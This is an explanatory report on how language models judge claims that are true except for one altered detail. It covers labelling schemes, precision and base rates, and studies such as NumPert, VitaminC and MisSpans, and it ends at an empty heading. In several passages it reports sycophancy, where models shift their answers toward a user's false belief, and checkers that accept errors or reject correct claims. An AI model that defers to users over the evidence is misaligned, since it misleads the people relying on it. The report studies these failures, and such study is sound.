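# How language models assess half-true claims with one detail changed

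## What counts as a half-true claim and a correct verdict on it

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to check facts. They paste in a claim and ask whether it is true, and developers build automatic checkers on the same models. But many claims are only partly true. In "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1921", the person, both prizes and the first date are right, but the second date should be 1911, according to the Nobel Prize website's chemistry page, *Marie Curie*.

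An altered claim is a true claim in which someone has replaced one detail, making only that detail false. The Curie sentence is an altered claim, and the same sentence with 1911 in it is its paired original. Researchers like altered claims because they know in advance which word is wrong and can compare the claim with the original. Errors outside the laboratory are messier, so the broader term "mixed claim" covers anything with both accurate and inaccurate parts, however it came about.

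### Four ways to respond

A model that meets the Curie sentence can do one of four things:

- Flag the error: "The chemistry prize was in 1911; the rest is right." Flagging means naming the wrong detail, with or without the correction, while leaving the accurate parts standing.
- Accept the whole claim, either by calling it true or by building on it without comment (for instance, by remarking that eighteen years separated the two prizes).
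- Reject the whole claim: "That is false." A reader could come away thinking that Curie never won a chemistry prize.
- Hedge: "This is broadly accurate, though some details may need checking." Nothing in the answer points to the date.

A test that only accepts "true" or "false" gives the same score for flagging the wrong detail and rejecting the whole claim, although the user learns far more from a flag. Flags and hedges are also harder to tell apart than the list suggests. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false assertions in several languages, found that their corrections mix affirmation with pushback in ways that obscure the pushback. For example, an answer can include the correct year, 1911, and still leave a hurried reader believing it was 1921.

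### Wrong details and missing details

An omission half-truth states only correct facts but misleads by leaving something out. An example is "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics". Curie held only a quarter share of that prize, according to the Nobel Prize website's physics page, also titled *Marie Curie*, and her husband Pierre was among those she shared it with. A reader of the claim might well assume that she won it alone.

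Much of the research literature uses "half-truth" only for this second kind. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) calls half-truths "lies of omission". *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth more exactly as a factually accurate claim that leaves out evidence that would significantly change how plausible its implied message is. Its example is a politician who boasts that unemployment is at its lowest level in half a century and says this proves the government's policies work. The statistic is right, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count. An ordinary automatic checker compares the claim with the official figures and returns "true". To do better, a system has to work out what the speaker wants the listener to conclude, then look for facts that undercut that conclusion.

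Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, use "half-truth" for something close to an altered claim. They take a correct description of an image and add one plausible but wrong detail, so that "a dog" becomes "a dog on a skateboard" when there is no skateboard. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP scored the correct short caption higher than the longer false one only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They liken this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a story more likely once it has an extra plausible detail. CLIP is very different from a chatbot, so the number doesn't carry over, but the result makes it less safe to assume that a wrong detail always lowers a model's rating of the sentence containing it.

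Altered claims and omission half-truths call for different skills. To catch the wrong year, 1921, a model must know the right one and check the text against it. To object to the sentence about the 1903 prize, it must judge what the reader will infer, because that sentence is fine in a list of laureates but misleading in an argument that Curie worked alone. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, and a dataset with a "half-true" label may contain few altered claims or none.

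### How the labels change the right answer

In strict logic, "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. The Curie sentence joins a true statement about physics to a false one about chemistry, so the whole sentence is false.

Many automatic fact-checkers work with three labels (supported, refuted, not enough information), which come out in the same place. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles, instructs its checking model to answer "refuted" when the evidence contradicts the claim, and illustrates this with a claim that gives a founding year of 1850 where the evidence gives 1920. By that rule one wrong year sinks the Curie sentence. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, avoid most of the difficulty by splitting text into single-fact claims before anyone judges it. The physics half would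 then be supported and the chemistry half refuted, and their human annotators also mark the erroneous words in each refuted claim. (How to recombine the verdicts afterwards is a separate problem.)

The correct verdict changes when the labels include a middle option. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, has a fourth label called "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reproduces the evaluation form for a later competition on the same data. The form applies this label where "the claim has both supporting and refuting evidence". Read literally, that covers the Curie sentence, although the label was meant in large part for sources that disagree with each other. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a fact-checking company's comparison of five models, uses a five-point scale with a "Mixed" verdict. That verdict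 fits the Curie sentence better because it is for a claim with "both accurate and inaccurate elements".

Even then, the correct verdict is open to argument. Ibrahim (2022), in *Was Biden a 'Full Professor' at the University of Pennsylvania?*, applies the fact-checking site Snopes's "Mixture" rating to a claim with "significant elements of both truth and falsity". Snopes also has a "Mostly True" rating, which allows for inaccuracy in "some of the ancillary details", according to the rating table reproduced in Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes*. The year of Curie's second prize is probably ancillary if the point of the sentence is that she won twice, but not if the sentence answers a question about when she won the chemistry prize.

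PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements, matters most here because researchers draw so much test data from it. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) sets out six ratings. "True" requires that "there's nothing significant missing". "Mostly True" is for a statement that is accurate but "needs clarification or additional information". "Half True" means "partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context". A "Mostly False" statement "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts". "False" means "not accurate", and "Pants on Fire" adds that the claim is ridiculous.

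The three intermediate ratings all depend on missing facts or missing context. The Curie sentence omits nothing important but gives the wrong year. "Partially accurate" describes it, but the rest of the "Half True" definition doesn't, and "not accurate" also fits. Adair's rule for compound statements is to rate "the overall accuracy after looking at the individual pieces". An editor could therefore choose a rating, but two careful editors might choose different ones. These definitions are old but still used. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes the same wording in its instructions to models and adds "not enough information" as an option.

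Researchers often merge the six ratings into fewer categories, but they do it in different ways. The table compares the groupings used by Singamsetty and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues with two from *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025).

| PolitiFact rating | Sahitaj and colleagues, three labels | Sahitaj and colleagues, two labels | Singamsetty and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
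|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | mostly true | mostly true | true | true |
| Mostly True | mostly true | mostly true | true | half-true |
| Half True | half true | mostly true | half-true | half-true |
| Mostly False (earlier "Barely True") | mostly false | mostly false | half-true | false |
| False, Pants on Fire | mostly false | mostly false | false | false |

When a model calls a "Mostly False" statement half-true, one team therefore counts the answer as correct and another counts it as wrong.

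These choices can also change which model ranks first. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well models spot bad references in academic papers. Some of the bad references are invented, while others describe a real paper but get a detail wrong, such as the conference. Re-scoring the inaccurate references to real papers under a different definition of "hallucinated" changed which checker ranked first.

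Flagging the wrong detail works under all of these schemes, because a reader who learns that only the chemistry date is wrong can work out the appropriate label.

### Scoring, and why detection alone misleads

The detection rate is the share of altered claims that a model judges to contain an error. The model doesn't have to identify the right error, so rejecting the whole claim counts as detection. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the model judges to contain an error.

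Papers on classification mostly use a slightly different vocabulary. Recall, for a given label, is the share of items truly belonging to that label that the model finds; for the label "contains an error", recall and detection rate are the same number. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. F1 combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

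and stays low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 5% of claims are altered and a lazy model calls everything true. Its accuracy is 95%. Its F1 is about 0.97 on true claims and zero on altered ones, which makes a macro F1 of about 0.49.

Macro F1 can still hide a large difference in recall between true and false claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini reached a macro F1 of 0.698 on a set of political claims, but its recall was 0.923 on false or mostly false claims and only 0.522 on true or mostly true ones. It caught most of the false claims partly because it tended to rate claims as false.

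Scoring by pairs guards against this by giving the model credit only if it judges both the altered claim and its original correctly. On 100 such pairs, a model that calls everything false gets half of its 200 verdicts right but no pairs. A model that catches 90% of the altered claims and wrongly calls 20% of the originals false gets between 70 and 80 pairs right, depending on how many pairs contain both kinds of mistake.

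On the paired test, 90 of the model's 110 alarms are right, a precision of 82%. But half the claims in a paired test are altered, and the share is far lower in most real text. Suppose the model checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are altered. It catches 45 of them, but it also raises an alarm on 20% of the 950 true claims, which is 190. Only 45 of its 235 alarms are right, a precision of about 19%.

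In general, if $\pi$ is the share of claims that are altered, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-made images. If 1% of items are synthetic, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the real ones, only about 48% of its alarms are right. Ignoring $\pi$ is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

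The formula can also help a developer decide what to improve. In the example, reducing false alarms would raise precision more than catching more altered claims. If the model caught every altered claim, its precision would rise only from 19% to 21%. If it kept its 90% detection rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 5%, precision would rise to 49%.

Models that detect bad references about equally well can differ greatly in how often they flag good ones. Kim and colleagues report that, working from memory on the references in *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% of the bad ones and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91.1%, but their false-alarm rates were 15.4% and 70.2%. If 5% of the references were bad, about 24% of the Claude model's alarms would be right, compared with 6% of the DeepSeek model's.

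The realistic value of $\pi$ depends heavily on the source of the text. Niwa and colleagues had annotators check single-fact claims from language models' answers, and 21% of the claims that the evidence could settle were wrong. At that rate, about 54% of the alarms from the model in the example would be correct. But the questions came from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and the answers came from old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of wrong claims is probably much lower for current models on everyday questions, and precision would drop with it.

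### Three reasons for a miss

A model might accept the whole Curie sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack the correct date of the chemistry prize, 1911. It may give that date when asked directly but not compare it with the sentence. Or it may have the date but go along with 1921 because the user seems to believe it. A detection rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. Search access would help a model that lacks the date but might do little for one that is deferring to the user.

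One way to isolate ignorance is to hand over the evidence and see how much improves. Niwa and colleagues did this. With nothing but the claim, GPT-5.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.549 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.600. When the models also received the passage that the annotators had relied on, the scores rose to 0.770 and 0.753. A large part of the closed-book failure was thus missing knowledge. The remaining errors need another explanation, because the deciding text was in front of the model. (Some of them may be faults in the answer key: when two further annotators relabelled a sample, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims.)

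Researchers can find cases where a model fails to check a claim by keeping the falsehood fixed and varying the request. *Pushback in a Haystack* compares how often models push back when the user asks them to verify a statement and when the user is only seeking information, and calls the difference the "pushback gap". A model that corrects 1921 in the first case but not in the second evidently has the correct date available. The Qwen 3.5 models had a smaller gap than the others in the study. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) identifies routine task requests as one thing that suppresses correction. An example would be a user who asks for a timeline of Curie's life and includes the wrong year in the request.

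Deference is the hardest of the three to define. It is usually called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, without new evidence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) records whether a model was correct or uncertain before the user stated a false belief, and what it answers afterwards. A change from the correct answer to the user's wrong one is fairly clear deference. The study also counts a change from uncertain to wrong as direct evidence of sycophancy, but that seems less clear, since a model with no firm answer might reasonably rely on what it has just read.

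The user may not be the reason a model accepts a wrong answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this by crediting the same wrong answer to different sources, and by having the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. If models accept the outside source's answer just as readily, then at least part of what looks like flattery is a general habit of believing the prompt. The paper also considers replies the user can no longer see, where a model that was only agreeing to please the user should change its answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* provides some evidence that the source matters, since models pushed back less against a statement credited to a textbook than against one credited to a friend. This looks more like weighing the source's reliability than trying to please anyone, although a model that can already give the correct date, 1911, shouldn't need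 to defer to either source.

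## Changing one detail and checking the verdict against evidence

A model given the Curie sentence and a passage dating the chemistry prize to 1911 only has to compare the two and notice that 1921 doesn't match. If it misses the error, lack of knowledge can't be the reason, and deference should have little effect because no user is arguing for the wrong date.

In this kind of test, researchers usually give the automatic checker the right passage, but in actual use the checker has to find it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models' accuracy was 14 to 22 percentage points higher when they received the correct evidence instead of the results of a keyword search. Detection rates from tests with supplied evidence are therefore closer to an upper bound than to what a user would get.

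### One claim, two versions of the evidence

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used Wikipedia's edit history to build VitaminC, a dataset that tests claims against pairs of nearly identical sentences. Annotators looked at about 305,000 revised sentences and found that the edit changed a fact in about 107,000 of them. For these, other annotators wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other, where possible, refutes. For example, one edit raised the figure for the Toyota Prius's worldwide sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that the Prius sold more than 5 million units is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one.

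Real Wikipedia edits mostly concern facts that change often, such as running totals. To cover other facts, the annotators also took claims from FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, and rewrote their evidence so that the correct verdict flipped.

Pairs like these expose shortcuts, such as calling a claim true because it shares many words with the evidence. A checker that relies on word overlap will give both versions the same verdict and get one wrong. Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases and figures, so that supported claims wouldn't share more words with the evidence than refuted ones. But the shortcuts they discuss most are judging a claim by its phrasing alone and answering from facts learned in training. A checker that uses either one will also keep the same verdict when the evidence changes.

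"Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence" tested ALBERT, a small language model, after training it on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. When the evidence was swapped for a passage that called for a different verdict, the model changed its verdict only 56% of the time. This rose to 86% when the training data also included VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with nearly identical passages, one supporting the claim and one not. Word overlap between claim and evidence may explain only some of the failures, because the experiment doesn't separate it from other shortcuts, such as judging a claim by its wording alone.

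Small models now do much better on this task without special training. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence changed. The model judged both versions correctly in 84% of pairs. Many of its errors were answers in the wrong format. Its accuracy on single items was 91%, or 97% excluding the unreadable answers.

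### Six ways to change a number

VitaminC changes the evidence and leaves the claim alone. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, did the reverse, which is closer to how an altered claim arises. They used QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers, with evidence, from fact-checking organisations. They dropped the claims labelled "conflicting" as too ambiguous and removed summaries from the evidence that could give away the verdict. This left 260 true claims and 604 false ones. They then changed the numbers in true claims in six ways and checked the results by hand:

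- Words: raise the number by 10% and spell it out, so that 350 becomes "three hundred and eighty-five".
- Rounding: multiply the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, round the result and put "about" in front.
- Range: give a range that excludes the number, so that 25% becomes "between 30 and 40 percent".
- Random: substitute a random number of the same length, so that 100,000 becomes 423,823.
- Negative: put a minus sign in front of a percentage.
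- Masked: hide the digits behind "#" signs.

They also made versions of the first three that should stay true: the correct number written in words, a rounded number close to the original, and a range that includes the original.

The main results cover Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of these were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which makes eleven setups. One prompt gave only the instruction, and another added one true and one false worked example. A third added six short examples of false claims, one for each kind of change, but the main results for this prompt cover only Qwen3 and Gemini. With every prompt, the models could answer only "true" or "false".

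The table shows how often models called the altered claims false when they received only the instruction. The GPT-5.4 Pro figures are from Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study, which made the same kinds of changes to a slightly different set of claims.

| Change to a true claim | Eleven setups in 2025, lowest to highest | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 79–97% | 89% | 90% |
| Range that excludes the number | 75–93% | 92% | 93% |
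| Wrong number, rounded | 68–95% | 94% | 93% |
| Number raised by 10%, in words | 56–86% | 86% | 86% |
| Negative percentage | 25–63% | 33% | 39% |
| Masked number | 11–26% | 20% | 17% |

Detection rates for the four ordinary substitutions ranged from 56% to 97%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro each detected about 90% of them overall, which shows no sign of progress between the two. Neither study tested the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

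### Is a claim with a hidden number false?

The summary of *NumPert* reports accuracy drops of "up to 62%" for leading proprietary systems. The figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash's result on masked numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model accepted 85% of the unaltered true claims but rejected only 23% of the masked ones, a difference of 62 percentage points. Some differences were larger, including GPT-4o's 73 points with the same prompt. Masked claims don't contain wrong numbers, so these results don't show that leading models miss most wrong numbers.

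One of the masked claims says that state offices bought "more than $#########" worth of vehicles in two years. The claim is incomplete but not false. The natural response is that it can't be checked as written, but the models weren't allowed to give that answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the # signs as a placeholder, found a figure of $11 million in the evidence and answered "true", which seems a reasonable way to read a sentence with a blank in it. When the prompt included an example of a masked claim labelled "false", the model called the vehicle claim unverifiable and answered "false".

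Masked claims omit a value instead of stating a wrong one, so they aren't altered claims in the sense used here, although Aarnes and Setty say in the 2026 study that the omission makes them false. Excluding masked claims raises GPT-5.4 Pro's overall detection rate from 74% to about 87%.

The negative numbers are a fairer test, since the evidence does contradict "-4%" if the true figure is 4%. Models often dismissed the minus sign as a typo, as many people would with "unemployment was -4%", because unemployment can't be negative. This is more dangerous in claims about growth or profits, where a minus sign turns a gain into a loss. A checker that corrects the sign without saying so and answers "true" has accepted the whole claim. The sample was small, though, and GPT-5 caught 17 of the 51 claims.

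### Small errors and tolerance

Of the four ordinary substitutions, wrong numbers spelled out in words were the hardest for models to catch. The small size of the error probably explains this. These numbers were only 10% off, while the rounded ones were off by 40% or 50% before rounding. Spelling out the number probably wasn't the cause, because most models accepted claims with the correct number spelled out about as often as the originals.

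Aarnes and Setty later sorted Qwen3-8B's verdicts by how much the number in the claim had been changed. The model was right 88% of the time when the number had changed by up to 10%, and 97% of the time when it had changed by more than 100%. Those figures include claims that were false before the edit, so they overstate how often the model detects the edit, but the trend is consistent with larger changes being easier to detect.

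The models' written reasoning suggests that some of them detected the small errors and still accepted the claims. One altered claim put federal money per reported Covid case at more than $330,000 in states such as Montana and $13,200 in New York, whereas the figures in the evidence were $300,000 and $12,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash considered the discrepancies and concluded, "The claim is essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". A human fact-checker might well agree and rate the claim "mostly true".

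If a model notices that a number is off by 10% but accepts it as close enough, a true-or-false test counts a miss, just as if the model had not noticed the error. The model might have received credit on a test that required it to identify the false words. Some of the misses on 10% errors are therefore disagreements about how exact a number has to be.

Other errors are harder to excuse because the evidence directly contradicts the claim. One altered claim said that blocking an expansion of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, had caused 34,000 veterans to lose their insurance. The highest estimate in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3 32B repeated itself for nearly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), mentioned the 23,000 figure 198 times and still got the verdict wrong. Its reasoning averaged about 876 tokens when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. Aarnes and Setty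 call this "overthinking". The extra reasoning may not cause the errors, since difficult claims would also take longer to reason about.

### True claims that models reject

A checker that rejects every small numerical discrepancy will also reject true claims that someone has rounded or reworded. The next table shows results for the range edits, where this problem is clearest. All the figures are for prompts without worked examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without extended reasoning.

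| Model | Wrong ranges caught | Harmless ranges rejected | Unaltered true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 56% | 17% |
| o3 | 91% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 93% | 18% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught slightly more of the wrong ranges than GPT-5, but it also rejected more than half of the harmless ones, about twice GPT-5's share. GPT-4o mini rejected few harmless ranges but missed a quarter of the wrong ones.

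The 56% figure for Gemini may be specific to that experiment. In the 2026 study, the same model rejected only 26% of harmless ranges, while its detection rate for wrong ones hardly changed. The rewordings are also less harmless than the name suggests. One example turns "over 30 million filed" into "over 25–35 million filed", which is hard to interpret. The date rule rounds to the nearest decade, so 2016 would become "about 2020", and a careful reader could fairly object.

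Awkward rewording can't explain the rejections in the last column, because those claims were unaltered. Even with the evidence supplied, GPT-5 rejected 24% of them and GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22%. After the researchers removed the summaries, some of the remaining evidence may not have been enough to settle the claim. Still, false-alarm rates this high would be a serious problem in practice. If 5% of claims were altered and a model caught 90% of those, only about one in six of the claims it rejected at these rates would have been altered.

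Rounding caused similar trouble for Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*. They generated claims from OECD statistical tables, then asked Llama 3.3 70B and a large Qwen3 model to check each claim against its source data. Llama often called a claim false if it involved any rounding. By that standard, a claim that gave 12.43 as 12.4 would fail. The researchers had deliberately allowed rounding to make the claims sound natural, so they changed the prompt to permit small differences. Qwen3 still called about 5% of the claims false, mostly because of rounding.

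Instructions can also make a model stricter. *NumPert* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode with a prompt containing six worked examples, all of them false. The model caught 88% of negative numbers, up from 59%, and 87% of the 10% errors, up from 83%. But it also rejected 37% of unaltered true claims, up from 28%. The examples may partly have taught it to answer "false" more often.

Two examples, one true and one false, had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3. It rejected fewer unaltered true claims (8%, down from 13%), but its detection of 10% errors fell from 69% to 46%. A developer who tests prompts only on altered claims would always pick the stricter prompt and not see that it rejects more true claims.

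### How far word overlap explains the misses

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, looked at how much real comparison the standard tests require. They had GPT-4o mini write out its reasoning on examples from nine datasets and kept the about 24,000 cases where its verdict matched the official label. Most of the reasoning was finding a passage that matched the claim, so a model that is good at matching text could score well even if it is poor at arithmetic or at combining several sentences.

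A very small model trained to check claims, with one billion parameters, made one error more than any other on general text. It accepted claims because their wording resembled the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. Relying on matching words can also lead a model to reject a claim that the document supports. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checking model, rejected "Water boils at 100C" when the document gave the boiling point as 212F, the same temperature.

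Training can make a model worse at comparing numbers. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on unaltered QuanTemp claims with their evidence. Afterwards it accepted 96% of unaltered true claims, up from 86%, but caught only 12.5% of the random numbers, down from 87%. None of the training examples was a true claim with its number changed, so the model could do well without comparing the numbers. ALBERT's training on FEVER may have had a similar effect.

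Adding altered claims to the training let Qwen3-8B catch at least 95% of every kind of change. But on the VitaminC pairs, the retrained model got both verdicts right only 54% of the time, down from 84% before any training. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that something had "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the altered claims but not for a claim that sets a minimum. Training on both datasets together raised the share of pairs it got right to 97%.

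For the larger general-purpose models, tolerance for small errors fits the results better than word overlap does. Replacing a number with a random one leaves every other word of the claim in place, so a model that relied on overlap would easily miss the change. Yet the eleven setups in *NumPert* caught 79% to 97% of these changes. They had more trouble with numbers that were only 10% off and written out in words, even though those claims share less text with the evidence.

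Overlap could matter more when the number appears in the evidence but belongs to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied numbers in papers written by AI research agents, which might, for example, report a standard deviation as a mean. A language model was given the evidence and asked whether each number could be traced to it. It accepted 19 of the 47 claims whose number came from the wrong source (40%), but none of the six other untraceable claims. It also recognised 95% of the traceable claims, so it wasn't simply accepting or rejecting claims indiscriminately. The sample is small, but 40% is much higher than GPT-5's miss rate of about 10% on ordinary wrong numbers. This suggests that when a claim is altered, a figure taken from the next line of a table may be harder to catch than an invented one.

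### Contradicted claims in science

The models in *NumPert* had to choose between "true" and "false". Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, added a third option, "not enough evidence", which shows whether a model that misses a contradiction accepts the claim or withholds judgement. They gave three small open models 2,035 scientific and medical claims, each with the five most relevant sentences from its source, and prompted them to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers. The source contradicted 152 of the claims, though not necessarily in only one detail.

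Of the 152 contradicted claims, Qwen3 8B identified 80%, Llama 3.1 8B 39% and Mistral 7B 27%. Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 61 and "support" for 32. Mistral answered "support" for 57, more than it correctly identified as contradicted. Qwen3 answered "support" for only two, but its caution also meant that it recognised just 63% of the claims that the evidence did support. Some of the "not enough evidence" answers may have been correct, because in a preliminary test on similar claims, the five evidence sentences left out the decisive one about 6% of the time.

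The models were of similar size and were given the same sentences and prompt, so the choice of model alone made a very large difference. These are cheap models that run on a laptop, and the two weaker ones are old, so the results are a reason for caution about low-cost checkers but don't show how well the leading systems would do.

The researchers also tried DeBERTa, an older kind of model trained only to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. It found 89% of the contradicted claims, more than any of the three language models, but only 15% of its "contradict" verdicts were right.

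### Names, dates, places and relations

The detection rates by type of edit come almost entirely from quantities and may not carry over to other details. Aarnes and Setty warn that their results may not extend to calculations with dates or conversions between units. A model that tolerates small numerical differences could miss a changed date. The numbers 1911 and 1921 differ by only about half a percent, but 1921 is the wrong year in the Curie sentence. A model that treats years as labels and matches them exactly would not have this problem.

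VitaminC also contains edits to non-numerical details. One changes the ancestry of the boxer Diego Corrales's father from Puerto Rican to African American. But Schuster and colleagues pool these edits with the numerical ones in their main accuracy scores, so the scores don't show whether a changed nationality is easier to catch than a changed total.

Kargi and colleagues test wrong objects and wrong relations separately, although in models that match captions to images. CLIP preferred the correct short caption to one with a wrong object added 40.2% of the time. When the addition was a wrong relation, such as elephants "away from" a log they were standing near, this fell to 27.8%. The gap was wider on a second set of images, with 46.6% for wrong objects and 24.2% for wrong relations. A likely reason is that a caption with a wrong relation can still name all the right objects, so a model that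 mostly checks which objects are present would miss the error. The same could happen in text when a claim swaps the buyer and the seller in a company takeover, since every name would still match the evidence.

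## Asking models to point to the false words

A true-or-false test like the one in *NumPert* would give a model credit for rejecting the Curie sentence even if it objected to the physics date, which is right. Localisation tests are stricter because the model has to identify the false words. (Splitting a text into sub-claims and judging each one can also narrow down where an error is.)

Models score poorly on these tests, partly because of how the tests work. The scores also depend on how many words a model marks, how many guesses it gets and how hard the researchers tried to hide the errors.

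### Marking the false words in news stories

In *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) paired each of 280 fake news stories with a real story on the same subject. Crowd workers had written 240 of the fakes by imitating the topic, style and length of a real article. The other 40 were celebrity stories that had circulated online. Two annotators, a computational linguist and an undergraduate studying English, read all 1,749 sentences and marked the shortest stretch of words that conveyed each false detail. They judged what was false using only the real story, not their own knowledge.

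Many of the sentences contain several false details, so the task is broader than finding the one error in an altered claim. In a sentence about international applications to American colleges, the annotators marked six pieces, including a percentage, the word "increase" (the real story reported a drop) and the misspelling "recieved". Some of the marked details are missing from the real story rather than contradicted by it, so they may not be false.

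Fifteen models received both stories and had to list the false words. Liu and colleagues scored the lists in two ways, and one sentence shows the difference. In the real story, California's clean-air agency votes to "push ahead with" stricter emissions standards, which the fake changes to "reevaluate". The annotators marked only "reevaluate", but several models marked "reevaluate their stricter emissions standards".

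Exact matching cuts the model's answer into two pieces: "reevaluate", which the annotators also marked, and "their stricter emissions standards", which they didn't. One of the model's two pieces is right, so its precision is 0.5. It found the only marked piece, so its recall is 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

Relaxed matching only requires the two selections to overlap, so the same answer gets an F1 of 1. A model that marked "Friday" instead would score zero under either matching method.

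The table shows how some of the models scored when the prompt had no worked example. The last row shows how well the two annotators agreed.

| | Exact F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.302 | 0.429 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.300 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.291 | 0.426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.287 | 0.420 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5 | 0.267 | 0.371 |
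| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.211 | 0.285 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.703 | 0.846 |

Most of the words that the best models marked did contain false information, so missed errors were a bigger problem than wrong flags, though Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two. The models had particular trouble with sentences that contained several errors. They also overlooked subtle changes, such as a fake story describing the Pizzagate conspiracy theory as a "controversy" where the real one had "hoax". Spelling mistakes were also commonly missed. DeepSeek often mentioned them in its reasoning but left them out of its list, understandably, since the models were asked for information that differed from the real story, with no mention of spelling.

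Disagreement about where a false span begins and ends lowers the scores, but it doesn't explain why the models trail the annotators. Relaxed matching adds about 0.13 to the best model's score and about 0.14 to the agreement between annotators. The best model's score is about 0.4 below the annotators' agreement with or without relaxed matching.

Some of that gap is probably due to the annotators' practice at the task. They refined their rules together over several rounds on 30 stories, while the models had only a page of instructions. Adding one worked example barely helped the best model, whose scores rose to 0.304 and 0.433. Oddly, GPT-5 scored below Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, when both used reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's specialisation in code may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that the score partly measures how closely a model follows the annotators'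 habits, such as splitting a long phrase into short pieces.

Models did better at explaining errors that someone else had found. When Liu and colleagues supplied the false words and the type of error, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations had an average similarity of 0.80 to the annotators', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That number isn't comparable with an F1 score, and the prompt included a template for the explanations. Still, the models had both stories in each task, and finding the errors looks harder than explaining them.

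### Other texts and other ways of scoring

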